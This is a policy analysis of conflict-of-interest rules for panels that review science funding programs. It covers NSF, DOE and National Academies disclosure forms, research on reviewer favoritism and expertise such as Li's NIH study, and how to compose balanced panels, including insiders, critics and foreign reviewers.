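The Academies' current form still lists research support among the relationships that can create a financial conflict, but it now exempts support that the funder awarded on merit and without restrictions on how the scientist does or publishes the research. An ordinary NSF or DOE grant appears to qualify for the exemption, which also applies to the questions about past relationships. A grantee of the program might therefore not have to mention the grant, except under a final question about anything else that could affect how the public sees the committee's objectivity.

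The exemption makes sense for most of what the Academies do. Suppose a committee is studying whether a pesticide harms bees, and one member has a federal grant to study pollination. The agency funding her can't stop her from publishing an awkward result and has no obvious reason to prefer one answer. If the Academies excluded everyone with such a grant, they would lose a large share of the country's academic biologists.

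She does have a stake in a review of the pollination program itself, because a bad verdict could end her grant. The agency still can't interfere with what she publishes about bees, but her freedom to publish doesn't remove that stake.

The Academies recognized this difference in 2003 for studies that would inform regulation. They listed two situations in which research money from an affected party was a conflict. In the first, the regulatory outcome could affect the money. In the second, the research bore directly on the subject and the sponsor limited the scientist's right to conduct or publish it independently. A scientist with full freedom to publish could still have the first kind of conflict. The exemption on the current form depends only on merit and restrictions, not on whether the committee's work could affect the money.

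The Academies probably don't intend to exclude grantees because of their employers' interests. A strict reading could still exclude many of them, since a university that receives grants from the program has money at stake and the Academies have no merit exemption for employment. But that reading would also exclude everyone else at the university, which would make the exemption nearly useless to academics.

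The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021), a nonpartisan watchdog group, criticized the exemption three months after the new policy took effect. It said the wording could create "massive loopholes", arguing that a doctor who depends on a drug company's research money has a conflict whether or not the company attaches conditions to it. It wanted the Academies to disqualify people for almost any relevant relationship from the past ten years and to publish any necessary exceptions.

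POGO's main example was an Academies committee on drugs that go to waste because companies sell them in oversized vials. At least seven of its 14 members had current or past financial ties to drug companies that the committee's report did not mention, and two more had conflicts that the Academies had publicly disclosed as unavoidable. One of the seven was an expert witness for the drug company Merck, at $875 an hour, while he sat on the committee. This is decent evidence that the Academies disclosed too little. It is weaker evidence about the merit exemption, because the committee's report came out in February 2021, before the new policy, and expert testimony is not a merit-based grant.

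The ten-year rule would also work badly in a small field where one funder has paid for most of the work. Nearly everyone with the necessary knowledge will have taken that funder's money within ten years, so the published exceptions would become the normal way to appoint a panel. Drug pricing is different, because the Academies can probably find economists, pharmacists and hospital managers without industry money if they look hard enough. A better fix would be to keep the exemption for general studies and withdraw it when the committee is judging the program that made the grant. That would restore the 2003 approach for the kind of study where it matters most, though it would again be hard to find enough people.

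### What the forms leave out

All three lists focus on ties that someone can document. They are weaker on rivalry, friendship, shared doctrine and the hope of future grants, all of which are common in small fields.

In January 2017 slides for its reviewers, NSF gave close personal friendship and "strong professional rivalry" as examples of possible conflicts. The 2026 form for panelists and visitors gives only friendship as an example. The Academies' 2003 appendix mentions substantial competitors in its guidance on awarding grants, but not in its guidance on program reviews. A rival could still fail the reasonable-person test, but few scientists would call themselves rivals, because most see themselves as simply disagreeing with work that is wrong.

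Conflict rules that exclude co-authors, former students and colleagues but not rivals make the panel more hostile to the program, because they remove the people who mostly want it to look good. The funder may believe it has made the panel neutral. A rival on a COV also gets to read competitors' unfunded ideas. NSF and DOE forbid visitors to use or disclose confidential information, but a rival will still know what was in the proposals.

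**Friendship.** NSF and DOE list close personal friendship as a conflict and depend on visitors to declare it. The Academies ask about it only through the general question at the end of their form. The NIH, the main American funder of medical research, treats members of a standing review panel as familiar with one another because they meet regularly, so when one of them applies for a grant, a different panel must review the application. None of the three lists in the table includes having served together on a panel. In a small field, the same people may have been reviewing one another's proposals for a decade, and a funder could find this out from its own records without asking visitors about their friendships.

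Under the 2003 policy, strong views did not usually bar anyone, except people so committed to a position that they would not consider contrary evidence. But a fixed public position could become a conflict if it came with a duty, such as being president of a society that held the same position. Candidates now list the statements and publications from the past five years in which they took a position on a central issue. These lists identify people who argue in public but miss assumptions that a whole field shares, because researchers don't write articles defending what none of their colleagues doubts.

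The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* gives the example of a provisional committee of 13 that the Academies had announced to examine the need for monkeys and other primates in federally funded research, including how far other methods could replace them. According to the institute, an advocacy group, ten of the members had used animals in their research, and three had expertise in the alternatives, including two who also used animals. None of this is a financial conflict on the Academies' form. The institute has its own position, and a committee on primate research needs people who have done some. But someone who has spent twenty years learning a method stands to lose professionally if the committee finds that the method is no longer necessary, and that loss may matter more to her than $15,000 of stock, the level at which the Academies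 start to count an investment.

DOE's wording shows how easily a funder can build a shared outlook into a panel. On the form for its basic energy sciences program, DOE asks visitors for their views "as a representative of the basic energy sciences community". Someone in that role may find it hard to report that the community has been wasting its money. In 2003, by contrast, the Academies insisted that they appointed nobody to represent a point of view or an interest.

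**Hope of future grants.** The 2003 policy did not count possible future interests as conflicts because they are "inherently speculative and uncertain". A pending job application counted as a current interest, but the possibility of applying later did not. This is reasonable for jobs, since most people could apply for thousands of them. It is less convincing for grants in a field with one funder, where an active researcher will probably apply again. DOE has the same difficulty. It bars scientists whose applications are under review, but a scientist could still serve on the panel in May and apply in June.

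When an Academies committee was designing a grant program, any member interested in applying to it had to tell the Academies. The Academies then told the sponsor, which could limit the member's right to apply. A panel that judges an old program and recommends what to fund next does similar work, so its funder could ask each candidate whether they expect to apply for funding within two years. In a small field most would say yes, so the answers would be little help in deciding whom to exclude, but they would show which candidates had no plans to apply.

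### How quickly a pool shrinks

Suppose a foundation wants to review a program in a field where 120 people are qualified to judge the work. It first removes everyone with the most obvious tie, then does the same for the next most obvious one.

| Tie | Further people removed | People left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Holds a grant from the program | 50 | 70 |
| Works at an institution with a grant | 20 | 50 |
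| Has recently written a paper with a grantee | 25 | 25 |
| Has an application pending | 10 | 15 |
| Belongs to a rival group | 9 | 6 |

Each step is easy to defend, but together they remove 95% of the field. The six people left are too few for a panel of twelve. They may not cover all the subjects in the program, and one or two will probably be busy. The order of the steps doesn't change which six remain, but it does change how many people each rule appears to exclude. For example, thirty people have applications pending, but the table shows only ten because an earlier step had already removed the other twenty.

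If the foundation used NSF's or DOE's list of disqualifying ties without also screening for rivalry, 15 people would remain eligible, nine of them from rival groups. Any panel of twelve drawn from that pool would include at least six rivals. No member would have received the foundation's money, worked with a grantee or applied for a grant, but the program's scientists could rightly complain that at least half the panel were their competitors.

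The foundation could instead do as DOE does and bar only the 30 people with pending applications, leaving 90 eligible. Between 40 and 60 of them would have no grant from the program, depending on how many of the applicants are also current grantees. DOE suggests that a quarter of the members should have no direct support. That would be only three people on a panel of twelve, and the foundation could easily find twelve people without grants.

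Most of those 40 to 60 people would still be colleagues or co-authors of grantees. How much this matters depends on the panel's task. Suppose a visitor has written papers with two of the fifty grantees. If the panel is checking how the foundation handled individual files, she can leave those two grantees' files to others. If it is deciding whether the whole program was worth the money, she can't step aside for just those two, because the verdict covers all the grantees together. The foundation can therefore keep its list of disqualifying ties fairly short for a process review, but it needs to be more careful about who judges the results.

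Barring pending applicants is practical because the foundation already has their names and needn't rely on anyone's honesty. It also gives the foundation some control over the size of the pool of eligible reviewers through its choice of meeting date. Hardly anyone has an application pending just after a round of decisions, while half the field might just after a deadline. People who applied in the last round still care about the program after they receive a decision, and those who were turned down may care more. A bar on anyone who applied within the past year would be harder to get around by choosing a convenient date.

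The nine rivals are still among the 90 because none has an application pending. But they now make up a tenth of the pool instead of three-fifths, so the foundation can choose how many of them to include.

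## What studies show about reviewers with ties to those they judge

Conflict-of-interest rules are based on the assumption that reviewers favor people they know. Studies of grants, academic jobs and journal papers mostly support this, although the bias is usually modest. But reviewers who work close to a subject can also judge it better, and a funder that bars them loses their expertise. None of these studies covers panels that review a whole program after it has been funded, so a funder has to decide which findings apply to its own case.

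### Favor towards associates

The best-known early evidence comes from Sweden, where Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, analyzed the scores that reviewers gave to applicants for postdoctoral fellowships in medicine. Applicants from the same institution as a reviewer received a "friendship bonus" of 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 4, according to Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*. The original study is more famous for finding that reviewers underrated women. When Sandström and Hällsten later repeated the analysis on newer applicants to the same competition, women scored about 10% higher than comparable men, but applicants who knew a reviewer still received a bonus of about 15% of the score.

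Both studies compared applicants with similar publication records, but that doesn't show whether the bonus was deserved. A reviewer who works near an applicant may know that she is unusually careful, or that her best paper is about to appear. Strong institutions also supply more reviewers, so their applicants are more likely to share an employer with a reviewer.

In Spain, officials assigned evaluators to academic promotion committees by lottery, so chance determined whether a candidate faced a former adviser or co-author. Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) found that, among these candidates, those who drew a connected evaluator were more likely to win promotion. Because the assignment was random, this can't have been because connected candidates were better than the rest, but their evaluators may still have known more about them.

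Teplitskiy and colleagues cite similar results for Korean research grants, where the favoritism was slight, and for promotions in Italy. In the Italian case, connections to candidates explained only 0.2% of the variation in evaluators' decisions after the researchers controlled for differences between candidates.

### How Li separated knowledge from favoritism

When a committee funds an unusual number of applicants whose work one of its members knows well, that member may be favoring them, or may be able to vouch for good proposals that strangers were unsure about. The economist Danielle Li found a way to tell these apart using NIH records. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), a working paper, explains the method. Its figures differ slightly from those in the article she published four years later.

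She studied 93,558 applications made between 1992 and 2005 for the R01, the NIH's standard project grant. For each one, she had the score, the decision and the names of everyone who attended the review meeting.

**Measuring quality.** Li needed to measure the quality of every application, including the rejected ones. The NIH expects such strong preliminary results that applicants have often nearly finished some of the work, and they tend to publish it whether or not they get the grant. She therefore counted the eventual citations to papers the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the meeting. Grant funding and publication both take time, so the grant is unlikely to have paid for those papers. As a check, she compared funded and unfunded applications with the same score and found no systematic difference in this measure.

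She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations and also write better applications, so in a simple comparison the effect of merit would look like an effect of connections.

NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who come in as needed. The two groups have similar publication records, and many people serve in both roles at different times. But permanent members have more influence. They typically give the first assessment of eight to ten applications per meeting, compared with one or two for a temporary member. So Li compared applicants in the same meeting who had the same total number of related reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones. If a permanent member has cited one applicant and a temporary member has cited another,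 the two applicants should be about equally good, but the first has a more influential related reviewer.

**Separating the two effects.** She then estimated an equation which, slightly simplified, is:

Chance of funding = a + b × P + c × (Q × R) + d × Q + e × T + controls

P is the number of permanent members who have cited the applicant, and T is the total number of members who have. R is 1 if at least one permanent member has cited the applicant and 0 otherwise. Q is quality, measured in hundreds of citations. The controls include the applicant's earlier publications and grants, and the specific meeting.

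If reviewers favor related applicants regardless of quality, b will be above zero. If reviewers are better at judging the quality of related applications, c will be above zero, because a related applicant's chances will rise faster with quality than an unrelated applicant's.

Li found that each related permanent panel member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 0.5 percentage points, regardless of the application's quality. The average chance was 21.4%, and the gain was as large as that from improving quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But quality also counted for more when a permanent member knew the work. An additional 100 citations was associated with a rise in the chance of funding of 0.67 percentage points for applicants without a related permanent member and 1.09 points for applicants with one.

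### What this implies about barring related reviewers

To weigh the two effects, Li estimated what each committee would have funded if it had treated applicants related to permanent members like everyone else. About 2,500 applications would have had a different outcome, and related applicants would have won 4.5% fewer grants. The resulting set of projects would have produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and papers. This means the related applicants who won grants partly because of their connections were, on average, better than the applicants who would have replaced them.

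In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) concluded more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary for general readers, puts the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers at around 3%.

This is fairly good evidence that barring related reviewers would not have improved the NIH's choices, but weaker evidence that it would have made them worse. The estimated loss is small and depends on a rough measure of quality. In the published version, more than three-quarters of the applications had no matched citations at all, so the estimate depends mostly on the minority that did. Li also estimated the effect of removing the related reviewers' influence, rather than observing committees in which unrelated reviewers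 had replaced them.

Her definition of "related" matters even more for conflict rules, because the reviewers she studied had merely cited the applicant. The NIH already kept co-authors, advisers, former students and colleagues out of the discussion and the vote. Her results are a good argument against extending the rules to everyone who works on the same topic, which in a small field would leave almost no eligible reviewers, but they don't support seating a grantee's co-authors.

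Citations are also a poor way to detect a mistake shared by a whole small field, because its specialists will keep citing work that depends on it. A reviewer who supported that work would look perceptive by Li's measure.

Li's comparison misses some harms of favoritism because it covers only people who applied. Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, quotes Li's worry that researchers who expect reviewers to be biased against their field or institution will put less into their research and applications. Li similarly told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural college may decide not to enter a field that looks clubby.

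Committees also differed far more than ties could explain. Li estimated how much a one-standard-deviation increase in an application's quality raised its chance of funding, both with and without the related reviewers' influence.

| Committee's rank | Actual decisions | Without related reviewers' influence |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25th percentile | −1.0% | −2.9% |
| Median | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| 75th percentile | 13.3% | 11.8% |

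Removing the influence of ties made committees slightly worse at every level in the table, but the gap between a good committee and a middling one was several times larger than that loss. In the bottom quarter or so of committees, better applications were less likely to win. Li suggests that some of these committees may have had other aims, such as funding newcomers, that are associated with fewer citations. NIH reviewers as a whole do have some ability to judge applications, since Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, found that review scores predicted how much other scientists would later cite the funded work.

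### Specialists who are harder on their own subject

A reviewer who knows a subject well may also be less impressed by proposals on it. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals for work on endocrine disease, and 142 accomplished faculty members each scored a random set of 15 from 1 to 10, giving 2,130 scores. Reviewers worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals. About a third had published on the disease, and the rest came from other areas of medicine.

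The team measured closeness by comparing the standard medical keywords for each proposal with those for the reviewer's own papers. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones (0.9 to 1.1 points, depending on the controls), a large difference given that scores had a standard deviation of 2.6. Reviewers got their proposals at random, so the lower scores can't be explained by specialists getting weaker proposals.

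Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists see more of a proposal's flaws. They doubt that rivalry was the cause, partly because a threatened reviewer should be hardest on highly original proposals close to her own work, and they found no sign of this. But the estimate was very imprecise (−0.38, with a standard error of 1.06), so the test could easily have missed an effect as large as the main one, and rivalry may have played some part.

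The experiment can't show whether the specialists were right to be harsh, because the team chose not to rely on any measure of true quality, which is hard to observe even after the research is done. The team calculated that ranking the proposals by the closest reviewer's score alone, instead of the average of about 14 reviewers, would have moved a typical proposal by 32 places out of 150. Some of that movement must be noise, since one person's score is less stable than an average. But after the team adjusted for some of the noise, the two rankings of the better proposals moved further apart, which suggests that the specialists noticed something the larger group had missed.

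The most original proposals also got lower scores from both near and distant reviewers. This finding is less certain, because nobody can assign originality at random and the finding is based on only 689 of the scores. If it is right, bringing in outsiders will not by itself protect a program's more unusual projects.

This seems to contradict Li, who found that closeness helped applicants. One possible reason for the difference is that NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them in committee. Another is that the two studies measured closeness differently, one by citations and the other by shared keywords. Scientists usually find the papers they cite useful, but two who share keywords may have disagreed about the same disease throughout their careers.

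### Friends, schools of thought and rivals

The study by Teplitskiy and colleagues is the closest to a review of results, because its reviewers judged finished work. It covers 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal asks reviewers whether a paper is scientifically valid, not whether it is important, and it accepted about 70% of submissions at the time of the study. Reviewers therefore had little reason to favor a friend or hold back a competitor. They could see the authors' names.

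The researchers scored each recommendation from 1 for rejection to 4 for acceptance and mapped who had written papers with whom. They compared reviewers of the same manuscript, so differences in quality between manuscripts could not explain the result. In first-round reviews, reviewers who had ever written a paper with one of the authors scored the manuscript 0.23 points higher than those with only remote connections. In a separate estimate, past co-authors recommended rejection about 7% of the time and the most remote reviewers about 20%.

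Reviewers who had never worked with the authors but shared a co-author with them scored manuscripts about 0.14 points lower than past co-authors did and 0.09 points higher than the remote reviewers did. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that these reviewers have little to gain from nepotism, and that a shared school of thought better explains their scores. Scientists tend to work with people who agree with them about which methods to trust, so a reviewer and an author who share a co-author will tend to agree about methods too.

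If they are right, recusal deals with only part of the problem. A funder that bars a grantee's co-authors still has the co-authors' other collaborators on its list, and in a field of 120 people they may be nearly everyone left. These reviewers may believe they have no connection to the grantee, and asking them about friendships and money would not reveal their bias.

The study's main comparison may exaggerate how favorable a typical co-author would be, because it did not adjust for whether authors had suggested the reviewer. Editors chose the reviewers, but authors had suggested more than half of the past co-authors who served, and they presumably suggest people who like their work. The study also can't show whether co-authors were too kind or other reviewers too harsh. Co-authorship and the reviewer's prominence together explained less than 1% of the variation in scores for the same manuscript.

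Rivalry is harder to study because there is no public record of who a reviewer's rivals are. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) created rivalry in an experiment in which people judged one another's creative work. According to Teplitskiy and colleagues' description of the experiment, stronger competition led to more self-serving reviews and more disagreement among reviewers. This supports treating direct competitors as having a conflict of interest. But it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be among scientists, who have reputations to protect and may meet the people they judge at conferences.

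*Potential bias in peer review of grant applications*, a study of the Swiss National Science Foundation, offers an indirect hint about the effect of ties. Reviewers based abroad gave more favorable scores than reviewers at Swiss institutions, and adjusting for other factors changed this little. The Swiss reviewers may have been competing for the same money, or they may have known more about the applicants' weaknesses. In either case, a funder that brings in foreign experts because they seem neutral may also get more favorable scores.

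### What carries over to a program review

In a grant competition, much of an insider's value lies in predicting better than a stranger whether a method will work. A program review happens after the work is done, so a competent outsider can read the papers and try the software, and the insider's advantage should be smaller. Insiders may be no less partial, though, since the neuroscience reviewers favored their associates even when the work was complete and the manuscript was supposed to contain everything they needed. The case for using insiders is therefore weaker in a program review than at the NIH, at least for questions that reviewers can answer from the published record.

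There is still a case for using insiders, because they may know things that papers leave out, such as that two other laboratories tried and failed to repeat a celebrated result. The medical school experiment also suggests that specialists notice problems that a capable scientist from a neighboring field would miss. Both points support having insiders judge technical soundness when a funder divides the review questions among different reviewers.

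Li based her study on a simple model of a reviewer who gets a private benefit, B, when a related application wins. An unbiased reviewer recommends an application if its expected quality is above a threshold, U. The biased reviewer recommends a related one if its expected quality is above U − B. The committee still learns something useful from a recommendation when B is small, but if B is large enough, the reviewer recommends so many weak applications that the committee does better to ignore the advice.

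An NIH reviewer usually gains little when a scientist she has cited wins one grant. A grantee judging the program that pays her salary has much more to gain from a favorable review, so Li's finding that reviewers' knowledge slightly outweighed their bias may not hold for her.

The prospect of future money may also bias reviewers in unexpected directions. When applicants compete for a fixed budget, rivals benefit if one group loses. But a good verdict on a whole program may persuade the funder to enlarge the budget, which would also help the rivals and give them a reason to praise work they privately think is poor. If they expect a bad verdict to move the money to their own approach, they have a reason to criticize work they privately think is good. Before assuming that rivals will be hostile, a funder should ask what they expect to happen after each verdict.

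None of these studies measures how people behave when they have to defend their own past choices. A panelist who advised on the original awards, or told colleagues for years that the approach was promising, would probably judge the program more kindly. But this is a guess, and the size of the effect is unknown.

The share of committee members with ties to the work also matters. An average meeting in Li's data had about 30 reviewers, only two of whom had cited the average applicant. The others could listen to those two, question them and outvote them. In a small field, ten of a panel's twelve members might have ties to the work. Li's results can't show what happens then, because her committees were almost never in that position.

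A modest lean can also matter more when a panel judges many projects together. Suppose a panelist scores forty projects on the four-point scale from the *PLOS ONE* study, and each score is typically off by 0.86 points, the standard deviation of first-round scores there. If those errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, leaving her average score for the program off by about 0.14. But if she also leans towards every project by 0.23 points, as past co-authors did, her average rises by the full 0.23. That lean is small compared with the error in a single score, but larger than the error in the average. Few panelists have written papers with every grantee, but one who belongs to the same school of thought as the grantees could easily lean towards all forty.

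Severity causes a similar problem. If every reviewer in a grant competition scores a point too low, the ranking and the winners stay the same. But a program review often ends in an overall judgment, such as "excellent" or "disappointing", which the same harshness can lower. A foundation that has specialists review one program and generalists review another should not compare the two verdicts directly.

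A funder could look for these leans in its own reviews by giving each project to two readers, one with ties to the grantees and one without. With forty projects and errors as large as those above, the average difference between the two groups' scores would have a standard error of about 0.19 points, nearly as large as the lean itself. The funder would therefore learn little from one review, and would have to keep individual scores and declared ties from several reviews and combine them. The NIH destroyed its records of individual reviewers' scores after each meeting in the years that Li studied.

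## Choosing the panel

After conflict-of-interest rules shorten the list of possible reviewers, someone has to pick a dozen people from it. At DOE, the manager of the program under review has a say in the choice. The National Academies make the final choice themselves and let the public comment on the names.

### Who appoints the members

Under guidance from the DOE Office of Science, the chair of the advisory committee picks the chair of each committee of visitors (COV) after consulting the manager of the program under review. The COV chair then picks the other members after consulting the advisory committee chair and, if needed, the program. The program manager has no formal veto but can influence both steps.

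It makes sense to ask the program manager for names, because she knows which subjects the program covers and who has an application pending. But she also knows which scientists she likes working with. If the chair asks her for twenty names, she will probably think first of people she has funded, used as reviewers or met at the program's own meetings. This can skew the panel even if she isn't trying to rig it, and a chair from another specialty may not notice who is missing. DOE could reduce this risk by having someone else draw up the first list, perhaps from the names on recent papers, and asking the manager only to correct it.

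Program managers would usually prefer a friendly panel, but pressure could also come from an under secretary who wanted to close a program and might prefer a hostile one. Under the DOE Office of Science charter for the new merged committee, the under secretary for science picks the chair and the members, and DOE must approve any subcommittee. The DOE Office of Science's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* page shows that an under secretary could already appoint and remove members of the earlier committees. But those committees had separate chairs, whereas now a single appointee will choose the chair of every COV.

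DOE's guidance, written for the six former committees, recommends that a quarter of a COV's members come from the parent advisory committee and requires at least one. The merger also makes this practice awkward, because a quarter of a twelve-person panel is three people, about as many as the merged committee has for any one field. Those three would probably be the committee's only specialists in the subject, and they would help decide whether it accepts their own report. DOE may yet change the guidance.

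The National Academies give the sponsor less influence. Under their 2003 policy, they accepted suggestions from sponsors, interest groups, scientists and the public, but the final choice rested "solely with the institution". A sponsor's employees could not ordinarily be members. For federally funded studies, the law also requires the Academies to publish appointees' names and short biographies and to let the public comment. According to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*, these appointments are provisional at first, and the public has 20 days to comment. A new comment period opens whenever someone joins later.

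Public comment can reveal a tie that a candidate forgot or that the form doesn't cover. It works best when organized groups are watching, because commenters have less than three weeks to look into fifteen careers. In a small field, the people who know most about a candidate may be reluctant to object, since the candidate could review their next paper. A funder that copies the procedure should therefore accept confidential comments. It should also ask commenters who is missing from the panel, because most people will otherwise respond only to the names they see.

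At the National Academies, a discipline seems more likely than a sponsor to capture a panel. The Academies find candidates largely through their elected members and past volunteers, and in a small field the people with honors tend to be those whose approach won. The sponsor still has some indirect influence because it pays for the study and may pay for the next one. In their policy for oversight boards, the Academies warn that members may defer too much to a colleague who works for a sponsor, especially if that colleague is senior or the Academies depend heavily on the sponsor's money.

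A private foundation often has neither an advisory committee nor a contract with the Academies, so the program officer who made the grants is the obvious person to choose the panel. The foundation's board could at least appoint the chair and let the chair choose the other members.

### When most of the panel are grantees

DOE's guidance has three provisions that matter particularly in a small field:

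- Nobody with an application or other action pending in the program may serve.
- It is "a good practice" for at least 25% of members to receive no direct research support from the program.
- Expertise on any topic should not rest on one person alone.

Only the bar on pending applications is an absolute rule. A program that follows the recommended practice, which reserves a quarter of the seats for people it doesn't directly fund, can still fill nine of twelve seats with its own grantees. One that ignores it could fill all twelve. Because the practice concerns only direct funding, a scientist funded by a neighboring DOE program counts toward that quarter, and someone whose closest collaborator holds a grant might too.

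The best argument for letting a program's grantees serve on its committee of visitors (COV) is that a COV mostly examines how the program handled its files. Grantees know from experience whether the program officer answers questions, whether the reporting rules waste time and whether reviewers understood their proposals. They can leave the review of their own files to other members. And some fields have few active researchers without DOE money.

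Grantees are a skewed sample of the people who have dealt with the program. They have all won money from it, so they are less likely to think it treats applicants unfairly. The bar on pending applications may skew the sample further. It removes grantees waiting to hear about a renewal but keeps those who have just received one, who probably feel most warmly towards the program. Most of them will also need the same manager's support again in a few years.

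Recusal doesn't help with DOE's question about the whole portfolio. On a twelve-member committee of visitors (COV) with three unfunded members, those three have to persuade nine people who benefit from the program. DOE also lets a COV split into smaller groups to examine parts of a program. If the twelve members form four groups, the panel needs a fourth unfunded member to have one in each.

NSF has also reserved a quarter of the seats, but for a different group. According to the 2017 slides for the National Science Board, at least 25% of a COV's members were to be people who were not serving on any NSF advisory committee and had not applied to the program for at least five years. In a small field, such people probably work abroad, in industry or in another discipline, or have retired, so NSF's quarter brings in outsiders. DOE's quarter could consist of people who applied last year and failed.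 They would be useful on a panel made up mostly of successful applicants, but they would not be neutral.

A panel with a quarter of its members holding no grant from the program is probably adequate for checking files, provided that one of those members reads each sample. A quarter seems too low for judging whether the program was worth the money. For that, a funder should aim for a majority with no grant from the program and no recent application to it, even if some of them know less about the subject.

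DOE's rule against relying on one expert for a topic is easy to overlook but valuable. A lone expert's opinion becomes the panel's opinion because nobody else can dispute it, and if she has to withdraw from a file, no other expert can review it. The rule doesn't require a topic's two experts to be independent of each other, so the panel may still get only one view if both trained in the same laboratory.

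The rule also affects how strict a funder can be about ties. Suppose the foundation with 120 qualified people in its field runs a program with eight topics. Barring only pending applicants leaves 90 people, or about eleven per topic. Applying a full list of ties leaves 15, or fewer than two per topic on average, and some topics may have nobody.

### Looking beyond the field's insiders

Adjacent experts are the easiest to add because there are many of them. For the program on forecasting eruptions from volcanic gases, the foundation could invite an atmospheric chemist who measures pollution from power stations. She could judge the instruments, the calibration and the estimates of error. She would find it harder to tell whether a rise in sulfur dioxide means that magma is moving or only that a blocked vent has opened.

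In the medical school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers further from a subject gave higher scores, so adjacent experts may be too easily impressed. They may also apply their own discipline's standards where those don't fit. A statistician used to clinical trials might dismiss a study of three eruptions, even though the volcano has erupted only three times since measurements began. Adjacent experts sometimes do have a stake in the outcome. If the foundation also funds atmospheric chemistry, a chemist on the panel may have colleagues who would gain if the volcano program lost money.

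People who have left the field understand the technical papers and no longer need the grants. They can often explain why the program made a choice that looks odd ten years later. However, their knowledge goes out of date, and their reason for leaving can bias them. Someone who retired after a successful career may want to protect the approach that built their reputation, while someone who left in frustration may want to show that leaving was right. A funder could include one of each, and should check how much of the program's work each did.

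Users are the best judges of relevance. An official who decides when to evacuate a town knows whether a two-day warning with frequent false alarms is useful. But she may not be able to tell good research from bad, and she has reason to prefer work that helps her this year over work that might help everyone in twenty years. If the funder relies on the program to suggest users, the program will probably name observatories that adopted its methods, and the panel won't hear from those that tried the instruments and stopped using them.

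Specialists in research evaluation know how to draw a sample, choose a comparison and ask grantees questions that don't invite flattering answers. They are the most likely to notice that a program's success stories came from its staff, or that publications rose just as fast among applicants it rejected. They usually can't judge whether a paper is correct, and may give more weight to whatever they can count. Many also earn their living from contracts with funders. One on a panel is probably enough, and a funder without a spare seat could hire one as an adviser instead.

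Known critics are the most useful panelists for finding assumptions that everyone else in the field shares, because they have often spent years arguing against them. But a critic may have a reputation to defend and an alternative that would benefit from the program's money. Some will not give the program credit for anything. A funder could test for this before appointing critics by asking each one which findings would count in the program's favor. It should also ask committed supporters which findings would count against the program, since they can be just as hard to persuade.

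If a panel of twelve has only one critic, the other members can dismiss her objections as a personal habit and outvote her each time. Two critics who object for different reasons are harder to ignore.

For the volcano program, a panel of twelve might look like this:

| Members | Seats | Main task |
|---|---:|---|
| Volcanic gas specialists, two with grants from the program and two without | 4 | Technical soundness |
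| An atmospheric chemist, an earthquake scientist and a statistician | 3 | Methods and data |
| Observatory or civil protection officials, one from a place the program never funded | 2 | Usefulness |
| A former grants manager from another science | 1 | Handling of proposals |
| A specialist in research evaluation | 1 | Sampling and comparisons |
| A critic of gas-based forecasting | 1 | Assumptions the specialists share |

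Only two of the twelve panelists are grantees, compared with nine under DOE's recommended practice. This leaves technical coverage thin. If the program has four topics and each specialist can handle two, the four specialists are just enough to give every topic two readers. A program with eight topics would need more specialists or a narrower charge. The foundation might also give the earthquake scientist's seat to a second critic, if it can find one who understands the data.

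### Foreign panels and the Dutch system

A funder in a small country often recruits reviewers from abroad, because the country's own experts all know one another. Foreign researchers rarely hold the funder's grants and don't have to keep working with the people they criticize. They can also compare the program with work elsewhere. But they may not know what the program's budget could buy, what the law allowed it to fund, or which problems matter locally.

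Foreign reviewers bring biases of their own. In the Swiss grant study, reviewers based abroad gave more favorable scores than reviewers at Swiss institutions. Visitors may be polite to their hosts, or hope for an equally kind review when their hosts visit them. They can also benefit from praising a rival country's program, because they can then tell their own government that their country has fallen behind.

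In a small field, a reviewer from abroad may still belong to the community under review. According to the biographies in the National Academies' *Nonhuman Primate Models in Biomedical Research* (2023), Melanie Graham served on the American committee on primate research while also advising a British review of such research. As a foreign expert, she gave the British funders distance from their own institutions but not from the method, because her own work included transplant research in primates.

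The independence of an international panel also depends on who nominates its members. The IAP asks its member academies to put forward candidates and check them for conflicts and bias, because they know the candidates best. But this leaves the checking to academies that may want their own scientists on the panel. The IAP makes the final choice and asks prospective members to sign a statement that they have no unacceptable conflicts. The statement doesn't cover bias, which the IAP considers too subjective to judge.

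The Netherlands has used visiting panels for decades. Its universities, its research council and its national academy agreed on the current rules, the Strategy Evaluation Protocol for 2021 to 2027. Every six years, a panel that usually includes several foreign researchers visits each research unit, such as a department or institute. It judges the unit's research quality, its relevance to society and its viability, meaning how well prepared it is for the coming years. The panel reads the unit's own account of its aims and results before interviewing staff.

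Panels often have around five to eight members. Members sign a declaration of impartiality, and their ties to the unit should not be close enough to sway their judgment. A panel now usually includes a doctoral candidate and an early- or mid-career researcher. They see different problems than professors do, but including them leaves perhaps four senior researchers to cover a whole department. A panel that small will often have just one expert on a topic, which DOE tries to avoid.

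Foreign members haven't made Dutch panels especially severe. Under the previous protocol, panels scored units from 1 (best) to 4, and most units received a 1 or a 2. This doesn't prove the panels were lenient, because Dutch research is strong by international standards. But when nearly every unit scores well, a university can learn little from the scores about what to change. The current protocol has no numerical scores.

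A more basic weakness is that the university's own board appoints the panel. The board wants to know about problems, but it also benefits from a public report that praises its departments, and the unit under review may suggest panel members. The panel also judges the unit largely against aims the unit chose. A funder could copy the use of foreign members and interviews, but it should choose the members itself. It should also ask whether grantees met their own goals and what the money could have achieved elsewhere.

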